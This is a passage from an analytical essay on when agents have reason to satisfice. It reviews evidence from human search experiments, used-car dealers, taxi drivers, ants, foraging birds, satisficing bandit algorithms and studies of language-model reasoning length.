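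### The premises that complete the argument

The argument needs four further premises to show that an agent has a reason to satisfice.

1. The best option is too hard to compute, or the assumptions used to find it are doubtful in ways that could change the choice.
2. The agent cannot remove that difficulty at an acceptable cost.
3. It can recognise a good-enough option without relying on the same calculation or the same doubtful assumptions.
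4. Looking further costs something, or an option may disappear while the agent looks.

The driver with a reliable map has no reason to satisfice because her problem doesn't meet the first premise. The buyer with two unequal estimates does meet the first premise, but she may be able to correct her estimates or hire a surveyor for the other house. *Rational Misspecification*, by Eilat and Eliaz (2025), uses regret to put an upper limit on what someone with a wrong model should expect to gain from a better one. Similarly, the owner who would otherwise choose the auction should pay no more than $2,000 to learn the state of the market, since that is the most she could save.

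The third premise excludes cases like the one Marks describes, where the threshold applies to an unreliable estimate. The premise holds for a chess player who recognises a won position and for an owner who receives a cash offer. The fourth premise explains why the owner should not satisfice when choosing between the auction and the contract, because both are available and comparing them takes a minute.

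Simon's house owner meets all four conditions. She doesn't know the market, she doesn't have time to learn more about it, she can see what each offer is worth, and a buyer she refuses may not come back. Her built-in assumptions matter because they are doubtful and hard to check, not just because she has them. Step 1 should therefore say that many practical problems have built-in assumptions that are doubtful and hard to check. The argument then covers fewer problems, since it leaves out the road map, but makes a stronger claim about those that remain.

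## Whether people, animals and machines satisfice

Simon's house owner has good reason to satisfice, but real sellers may behave differently. A satisficer and an owner who has calculated her best threshold can accept exactly the same offers. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out how an owner searches as well as which offers she accepts.

### What would separate satisficing from optimising

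Satisficing and optimizing overlap even in problems with a known best solution. Suppose someone sees candidates one at a time in random order, can't go back to one she has refused, and wants the single best. The solution Artinger and colleagues describe is to reject roughly the first 37 per cent, remember the best of them, and take the next candidate who is better. They call this a satisficing strategy because the best early candidate serves as an aspiration level, but it is also provably optimal.

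People in experiments usually stop sooner, which can look like satisficing or impatience. Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller showed in 1999 that a shorter search is better for some other goals. Suppose an owner will get ten offers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and uses a rule of this kind. She has the best chance of taking the highest offer, about 40 per cent, if she lets three go first. If she wants the highest average price, she should let only two go. She then averages $17,333 instead of $17,250, although her chance of getting the highest offer falls to 37 per cent. An observer who assumes she wants the highest offer will think she stopped too early.

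Changing the cost of search is more informative. The optimising owner who held out for $18,000 when each offer cost her $200 should accept $16,000 if the cost rises to $800. A satisficer may also lower the price she will accept when search becomes expensive, but Simon's procedure doesn't specify by how much.

The number of options matters too. If earlier offers stay open, the best threshold is the same with four offers still to come as with forty, because it depends only on whether one more look is worth its cost. A satisficer who expects more from a long list might start with a higher level. (If refused offers disappear, as in the three-day sale, the optimiser's threshold does depend on how many are left.)

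Researchers can also look at the order of search. Suppose the owner pays $200 to approach any buyer and offers stay open. Local families offer between $14,000 and $18,000, with every amount equally likely, while developers are equally likely to offer $10,000 or $20,000. Families offer $1,000 more on average, but she should approach a developer first. Once she holds an offer of $16,735, she gains nothing on average by paying to ask a family, but asking a developer is worthwhile until she holds an offer of $19,600. Artinger and colleagues call the general rule for ranking options by such thresholds the Gittins–Weitzman index. An owner who started with the buyers who offer more on average would be using a simpler rule.

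Even these tests need an independent measure of the time, money and mental effort that search takes, and mental effort is the hardest of the three to measure.

### People

Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin ran an experiment in 2011 that recorded how people searched through a list of options. Each option was an amount of money written as a string of additions and subtractions, so participants had to do arithmetic to find its value. They chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 options and could change their selection at any time. The experimenters paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment, which gave them a reason to select the best option they had found so far. The sequence of selections therefore showed how their search progressed.

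Artinger and colleagues report that a satisficing model described this behaviour best. Participants moved from lower-value to higher-value options, which suggests that they evaluated the options one by one. They stopped when they found one above their aspiration level. They often missed the best option on the list, but generally chose the best of those they had examined.

Participants may instead have been optimising, taking the effort of searching into account. Harder sums make each option take more effort to check, so an optimiser should accept less, and Caplin and his colleagues did find lower thresholds when the sums were longer. But they also found higher thresholds on longer lists, which fits someone who expects a long list to contain something good and raises her threshold to match. An optimiser who needs the same effort to check every option would have no reason to raise her threshold,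 since earlier options stayed available. A defender of optimisation could reply that the effort per option was different on long lists, but would need evidence of that from outside the experiment.

Artinger and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who could practise came close to the optimal stopping rule. This result fits both Simon's claim that aspiration levels adjust to what the environment offers and the claim that people learn to optimise. Early choices, made before the aspiration level has settled, are therefore more useful than later ones for distinguishing between the two accounts.

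In 2006 Xavier Gabaix and colleagues gave people a simple search among three options with one hidden attribute each, and a harder one among eight options with nine attributes each. The best order of search can be calculated for the first task but is intractable for the second. Participants behaved as though they compared the value of stopping now with the expected value of stopping after one more look. Someone who follows this rule weighs costs and benefits, as an optimiser would, but looks only one step ahead. The rule goes wrong, for instance, when two facts are useless separately but decisive together. The results suggest that people can weigh costs without either solving the whole problem or keeping to a fixed standard for what is good enough.

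Ordinary purchases usually involve several attributes. In a 2012 study, Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe tracked people's eye movements while they chose among familiar brands of instant noodles. A model with a separate aspiration level for each attribute predicted the data much better than one based on expected utility. But after finding a brand that met every aspiration level, people gathered some more information before they stopped looking. The researchers called this a verification phase, which Simon's simple procedure doesn't include.

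#### Used-car dealers

Pricing by professional sellers is a better test of whether satisficing matters outside the laboratory. In 2016 Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer published a study of 628 dealers in the online used-car market. Nearly all of them applied Simon's procedure to their asking prices. They set a high initial price, left it alone for a fixed period, and then lowered it, usually by a set amount, until the car sold.

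An equilibrium model by the economist Hal Varian also fitted the market as a whole, including the average price and how much prices varied, but it did not predict how individual dealers changed their prices over time. Friedman could have accepted this limitation, since the maximising model was accurate about the aggregate. Simon's model correctly described the aspect of behaviour he thought economists had neglected.

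The study also identified what Artinger and Gigerenzer call the "cheap twin paradox", in which a dealer offers two almost identical cars at different prices. Suppose he lists a car at $20,000 and cuts the price by $600 after four weeks (the figures are invented). If he gets a similar car in the fifth week and lists it at $20,000, the older one costs $600 less. An optimising dealer should use what he learned from the first car's failure to sell when pricing both cars, but a dealer who follows a separate schedule for each car will not. The price difference might still make sense if buyers suspect a hidden fault in a car that has gone unsold for a long time, so the paradox is good evidence for the simple rule but not proof.

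Dealers also waited less time before cutting the price where the population was denser and there were more dealerships. Artinger and Gigerenzer see this as a sign of ecological rationality, because dealers in a busy market can tell sooner that a price is too high. If a fairly priced car has a 5 per cent chance of selling each day, the chance that it is still unsold falls to 25 per cent after 27 days. If the daily chance is 1 per cent, that takes 138 days.

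An optimiser would also wait longer in a slow market, so this pattern fits both satisficing and optimising. To show that the dealers' rule was optimal, someone would have to calculate the best waiting period and price cut for each market and compare them with what dealers did.

#### Taxi drivers

Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed in 1997 that taxi drivers stop work once they have earned a daily target. At first this looks like a mistake. A driver with a target of $200 works five hours on a day when he makes $40 an hour and ten hours on a day when he makes $20 an hour, earning $400 in total. He would earn $450 in the same total time if he worked seven and a half hours each day.

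But he gains the extra $50 only if he can tell during his shift that the remaining hours will pay well. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs found in 2020 that drivers' hourly earnings were barely predictable. They compared two utility models with four satisficing heuristics, and for the vast majority of drivers the heuristics better predicted when they would stop. Some drivers stopped after a fixed income and others after a fixed number of hours. The fixed-hours rule is also satisficing, because the driver stops at a threshold without searching for the best moment to stop.

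If earnings are unpredictable, a driver who stops at his target isn't giving up better hours than usual. He may then lose little by following the rule, so an observer can't infer from its simplicity that he is choosing badly. The rule's success also doesn't show that his target is the best one. Artinger and colleagues only speculate that drivers use experience to set a target that gives them a reasonable balance of income and leisure.

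Together, these studies support Simon's description better than his critics might expect, but they cover only some kinds of decision. The evidence that people use thresholds is also clearer than the evidence of how they choose them.

### Animals

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in small cavities. When a colony's nest is damaged, scouts look for a new site, and a scout that accepts one leads nestmates to it. Colonies can choose the better of two nests, so biologists wondered whether individual scouts compare sites.

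In 2011 Elva Robinson, Franks and colleagues showed that a simpler rule could explain the pattern. Each scout has a threshold for nest quality. If a site meets it, she starts to recruit, and if not, she keeps searching. Thresholds differ between ants, so a poor nest attracts some recruiters but a good one more.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 per cent of scouts would accept either of two nests, 60 per cent would accept only the good one, and 10 per cent would accept neither. If scouts are equally likely to find either nest first, 75 per cent end up recruiting to the good nest and 15 per cent to the poor one. Even if the poor nest is so close that nine scouts in ten find it first, 63 per cent still recruit to the good nest and 27 per cent to the poor one. The colony can therefore favour the better nest even though no ant has compared the two.

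Some of these ants would visit the poor nest, leave, and settle on the good one. An ant with a fixed threshold would accept the good nest even if she had never seen the poor one, so this behaviour does not show that she compared them. Robinson and her colleagues therefore argued that detecting comparison by individual ants requires carefully designed experiments. Their data counted strongly against the idea that each ant surveys the sites and picks the best, but did not rule out that ants compare one site with the next.

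The rival reading is that natural selection may have favoured thresholds that balance nest quality against delay, because further search postpones the move and leaves the colony exposed. The threshold model doesn't test this. In the model, individual ants can satisfice while the colony does something close to choosing the best available nest.

Animals that risk starvation more closely match a prediction of optimal-foraging theory. Suppose a bird must collect 30 units of food to survive the night. One source always gives 28, while another gives 20 or 36 with equal probability, which also averages 28. The bird will die if it chooses the reliable source, but has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the variable one. If it needs only 26 units, the reliable source guarantees survival, while the variable one still gives it an even chance. An animal that maximises its probability of survival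 should therefore prefer the variable source when it expects to fall short, and the reliable one otherwise.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) report in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* that studies since 1980 have found this tendency. They take this as evidence that satisficing is more than an approximation to optimising that takes less effort, since an animal's attitude to risk depends on whether it can meet its requirement. But the same behaviour follows from maximising the probability of survival, with a utility of 1 for living through the night and 0 for dying. Simon's basic procedure doesn't predict the change in attitude to risk, because an animal with no satisfactory option can only search further or lower its aspiration level, and a hungry bird can't lower the amount of energy it needs. In this case the optimising model predicts behaviour more specifically, although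 it also contains a threshold.

### Machines built to satisfice

Researchers can inspect a machine's decision rule directly. Some programs have an explicit aspiration level, while others only produce imperfect results. The clearest examples of programs with an aspiration level are algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. In this problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. It has to divide its trials between learning about the arms and using the one that seems best.

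The standard goal is to keep regret low. On each trial, regret increases by the difference between the best arm's average reward and the chosen arm's. In the satisficing version, the agent only has to find an arm whose average reward reaches a set level S. Thomas Michel and colleagues proposed a separate measure, satisficing regret, which counts only how far the chosen arm's average falls below S. Suppose the best arm pays 0.9 on average and S is 0.6. An agent that chooses an arm with an average of 0.7 a thousand times has an ordinary regret of 200 and a satisficing regret of zero.

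Michel and colleagues' algorithm, SAT-UCB, chooses an arm whose observed average reward reaches the satisfactory level, S. If no arm does, it explores with a standard optimising method that gives a bonus to rarely tried arms. An algorithm by Paul Reverdy and colleagues stops exploring once an arm is sufficiently likely to meet the satisfactory level. It therefore has two settings, the level of reward that is enough and the required probability that an arm meets it.

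#### The risk-sensitive model

Shinriki and colleagues analyse another algorithm, Risk-sensitive Satisficing. It gives each arm i the score

Iᵢ = ρᵢ × (r̄ᵢ − S),

where ρᵢ is the arm's share of all trials so far and r̄ᵢ is its average observed reward. The agent always takes the arm with the highest score. An invented example shows how the level affects the choice.

| Arm | Share of trials | Average reward | Score if S = 0.4 | Score if S = 0.8 |
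|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.02 | −0.06 |

With the lower level, both arms are satisfactory and the agent stays with A, which it has tried often. With the higher level, neither arm is satisfactory and the agent tries B, because B's small share of the trials reduces its penalty for falling short. Shinriki and colleagues compare this to the hungry animals' switch towards risk. The analogy is loose, because the animals prefer a source whose yield varies, which they may know well, while the agent chooses an arm it has seldom tried.

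Adding S to every score doesn't change the order, and it produces a more familiar formula:

qᵢ = (1 − ρᵢ) × S + ρᵢ × r̄ᵢ.

This resembles a Bayesian estimate in which the aspiration level is the prior guess for every arm, and the data get more weight as an arm's share of trials grows. The agent in effect assumes that an untried arm is exactly good enough. This is a built-in assumption in the sense of step 1, and it comes from the agent's goal.

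One consequence is what Shinriki and colleagues call pseudo-forgetting. They simulated an agent with a level of 0.6 and two arms that paid off 20 and 80 per cent of the time. The agent had to alternate between the arms for 100 trials and could then choose freely. An arm with an average of 0.2 and half of the trials has an estimated value of 0.4 under the formula. If the agent then abandons that arm, the arm's share of trials falls to 5 per cent by trial 1,000 and its estimated value rises to 0.58, although the agent has learned nothing new about it and deleted no data.

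Biologists could test this model by changing only an animal's aspiration level, for example by making it hungrier. The model predicts that the animal's valuation of an abandoned food source would then move towards the new level, whereas models in which memories simply fade predict a return to a fixed starting value. Shinriki and colleagues haven't compared their model with behavioural data, so their analysis doesn't yet show how real animals behave.

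#### When the level is wrong

The algorithm works best when S lies between the average rewards of the best and second-best arms. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.6, and S is 0.7. If we multiply each score by the total number of trials, every use of the best arm raises its score by 0.1 on average, and every use of the second lowers that arm's score by 0.1. An agent that starts with the second arm therefore abandons it. Akihiro Tamatsukuri and Tatsuji Takahashi had already proved that, with S in this range, total regret stays below a finite limit however long the agent continues.

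In this case only the best arm is satisfactory, so satisficing and optimising select the same option. But someone has to set S between two averages that the agent doesn't know at the start, so the guarantee relies on information that an ordinary optimising algorithm doesn't receive.

If S is 1, neither arm can reach it. Each use lowers an arm's score, by 0.2 on average for the best arm and 0.4 for the second. The agent always picks the arm whose score has fallen less, so it ends up using the best arm twice as often as the second. It wastes a third of its trials however long it runs, and its regret reaches about 200 after 3,000 trials. The agent is like an owner who refuses every offer because her price is above the market.

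Shinriki and colleagues add a rule that lowers the level as evidence accumulates against each rival being better than the arm that currently leads. If the leader has averaged 0.8 and its only rival has averaged 0.6 over ten trials, the rule reduces a level of 1 to about 0.91. If the rival has the same average after 40 trials, the level falls to about 0.80, and the agent has much less reason to keep exploring.

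The methods were tested in 1,000 simulations with eight arms, each with a random chance of paying off. With S halfway between the best two arms, the basic algorithm had lower regret than an improved version of SAT-UCB. With S fixed at 1, the basic algorithm's regret grew linearly, but the version that adjusted its level did better than the improved SAT-UCB. The finite limit on regret has not been proved for the adjustable version. The tests also used only rewards of 0 or 1, with odds that never changed.

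The simulations also include Thompson sampling, a leading optimising method. It keeps a probability distribution for each arm's average reward, draws one value from each, and takes the arm with the highest draw. Shinriki and colleagues use it as a baseline and don't claim that satisficing beats it. Their results show that a machine can satisfice effectively and that its level matters a great deal, but not that it should satisfice instead of optimise.

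### Machines that only fall short

Most machines that miss the optimum have no aspiration level. Gradient descent, for instance, favours solutions near its starting point without testing whether they are good enough. If every imperfect system counted as a satisficer, the term would apply to almost everything, and saying that machines satisfice would be uninformative.

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering are a harder case. They can spend more or less computation on a question, and nobody has to program a stopping rule into them. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) tested whether such models adjust their reasoning to the difficulty of a task. They gave 3,000 logic puzzles to two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models. One model in each pair had extra training to reason at length.

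Each puzzle describes a series of trials, showing which of its 3 to 16 variables were on in each trial and what the outcome was. Two of the variables determine the outcome by a known logical rule, and the model has to find them. It can check one pair after another against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate pairs that don't fit. Hu and colleagues had another language model classify the written reasoning by strategy. Its labels matched human labels in 86 per cent of a sample of 100.

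With few variables the models mostly checked pairs, and with more variables they shifted towards elimination. The shift was weaker for rules where the outcome depends on whether the two variables differ, and the Qwen models hardly used elimination for these at all. A plausible reason is that these rules leave much more to keep track of. Suppose 8 of 16 variables are on in a trial with a positive outcome. If the rule is that both must be on, the model can drop the 8 that are off and has 28 of the 120 pairs left. If the rule is that they must differ, 64 pairs remain and every variable still belongs to some of them.

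The reasoning also got longer as the puzzles grew, but a fixed procedure would take longer on a larger puzzle too. The change of strategy is stronger evidence of a trade-off, although the number of possible pairs and trials predicted it only modestly (the best statistical model had a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where a perfect fit would be 1).

Hu and colleagues measured the models' strategies, accuracy and reasoning length. Their conclusion that the models are resource-rational is an interpretation, because they didn't specify how much extra accuracy would justify more computation or calculate the best reasoning length for any puzzle. The models' training didn't explicitly reward saving effort, which makes the adaptation interesting but doesn't show that it is optimal. Hu and colleagues also mention that long reasoning may instead make up for the models' limited ability to keep track of intermediate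 results.

The study provides even less evidence about satisficing, because each puzzle has only one right pair, so the only acceptable answer is also the best one. To test for an aspiration level, researchers would need to give a model tasks with many acceptable answers of different quality and check whether it stops at the first one that meets a stated requirement.

#### When longer reasoning hurts

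In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) makes the stronger claim that more reasoning can lower the quality of answers to ill-defined questions. Bogdan put 45 questions to seven language models under five instructions, ranging from "answer directly" to "reason in about 15 steps", and ran each combination five times, which produced 7,875 responses. Bogdan judged 31 of the questions impossible to settle, such as forecasts of unprecedented events. The other 14 were controls with definite answers.

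For the unsettled questions, "cannot be determined" counted as the correct answer. The models chose it 77.1 per cent of the time when they answered directly, but only 62.1 per cent when they reasoned step by step without a length limit. Across the four reasoning conditions, accuracy was 12.7 percentage points lower than for direct answers. The estimated drop was 17.3 points (95 per cent interval 7.7 to 25.5) in a statistical model that allowed for differences between models and questions. On the controls, the raw drop was only 1.7 points.

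Bogdan fixed the main hypothesis and the criterion for success before collecting the data, which makes the result harder to dismiss as chance. But the effect varied widely between models. Three Qwen models showed it clearly, while the results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were in the same direction but neither was conclusive on its own. The weakest model, Phi-3.5, did better with reasoning. In a check that let the effect differ from question to question, the probability that the overall effect was real fell to 93.5 per cent, just below the 95 per cent that the main test required. Bogdan tested no models trained specifically to reason at length, and calls testing them the most important next step.

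An instruction to work through 15 steps may simply have led models to assume that the question had an answer. The controls can't rule this out, because they all had definite answers. Anything that made a model less willing to say "cannot be determined" would lower its score on the unsettled questions without changing its score on the controls. The experiment shows that such instructions made several models abstain less often, but not why.

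Bogdan's explanation comes from a theorem about an agent that doesn't know how reliable its own beliefs are. The agent learns something about the world from each further cue but also becomes more firmly committed to a view of its own reliability, which the theory penalizes. If the agent's uncertainty is large enough, it should stop after a limited number of cues. Under stricter conditions, its choices match those of take-the-best. The result depends on the penalty for commitment. In a simple version with yes-or-no cues, stopping after exactly one is best only in a narrow range of cases.

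The experiment didn't measure this uncertainty in the models. Bogdan had planned to score each question for it but sorted the questions by type instead, because the study hadn't collected the models' confidence in their answers. The experiment did measure a drop in abstentions, but the claim that the mechanism in the theorem caused it is still a hypothesis.

Abstaining is also different from satisficing. One question Bogdan used in development is about a firm that must decide whether to pay for a joint safety standard without knowing what four other firms or a regulator will do. In an early trial, a small model chose "cannot be determined" every time it answered directly and never when it had to reason. But the firm has to either pay or not pay, so a satisficer in its position would look for an acceptable action. Knowing that the best action can't be determined wouldn't help it find one.

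### A world bigger than the agent

Machines may still have to satisfice as computers get faster. The computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton propose the "big world hypothesis", that the world is always bigger than the agent. If so, an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, and may do better if it keeps updating an approximate one.

Suppose bids for houses average $15,000 in winter and $17,000 in summer, and an agent can store only one number as its prediction. If it has to keep that number forever, $16,000 is a sensible choice, though it is $1,000 off the average in both seasons. An agent that keeps adjusting its number to recent bids will be close most of the time and about $2,000 off just after the season changes. With room for two numbers and the date, it could learn the pattern and stop adjusting, but even a larger agent may meet patterns too long for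 it to store.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, express this idea mathematically by treating the agent as part of the environment. Earlier work usually imposed a limit on the agent, such as a cap on its memory, which a bigger computer could lift. The paper's example is the Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The game can carry out any computation, so a region of the grid could in principle contain an agent, and the rest of the grid would always be larger than that region.

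The grid also shows how slowly extra capacity can extend an agent's foresight. To predict one cell one step ahead, the agent needs to know 9 cells. Predicting two steps ahead takes 25 cells, 100 steps takes 40,401, and 200 steps takes 160,801. An agent that finds no shortcut therefore needs about four times the memory to predict twice as far ahead.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind is limited by its own capacity. They also argue that it does worse if it ever stops learning, but that depends on the goal they give it, interactivity, which rewards behaviour that keeps becoming more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past. Simon's foraging animal has a different goal. If its rule finds enough food in a stable environment, the animal can stop learning without going hungry.

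A big world doesn't imply satisficing either. The agents in the experiments try to maximize interactivity, and no level counts as good enough. The hypothesis strengthens step 3 of the argument, that real agents are finite, by making the limit relative to the world instead of to current hardware.

More computing power removes the case for satisficing in some problems. Artinger and colleagues give the example of finding the shortest round trip through 50 cities, which has more than 10⁶² possible routes. A simple heuristic is to always go to the nearest unvisited city. But specialised programs can now find a provably shortest route through 50 cities in seconds, because they rule out many routes without checking each one. Someone with such a program has no more reason to accept a merely good route than the driver with a reliable map. This progress is due more to better methods than to faster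 computers, and the methods are not guaranteed to work for every larger map.

In chess, if there are about 32 choices at every turn, making a computer a thousand times faster lets it look only two turns further ahead when it checks every line. It can then set a higher standard for a position before it accepts a move, but it still has to stop searching before the end of most games.

The computer's effect on the house owner depends on which of her costs it lowers. If it cuts the cost of finding another buyer from $200 to $2, and offers still range from $10,000 to $20,000, her best threshold rises from $18,000 to $19,800 and she expects to see 50 offers instead of 5. At two cents an offer, the threshold rises to $19,980 and she expects to see 500. A satisficer who found good offers this easily would also raise the lowest price she would accept.

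These figures assume that she knows the range of offers. With a faster computer she can work out the consequences of that assumption, but she can't confirm it without evidence about buyers. The computer may help her collect that evidence, but buyers may also use computers to predict what she will accept. Her market then changes as her tools improve, and the records she used to set her level become less reliable.
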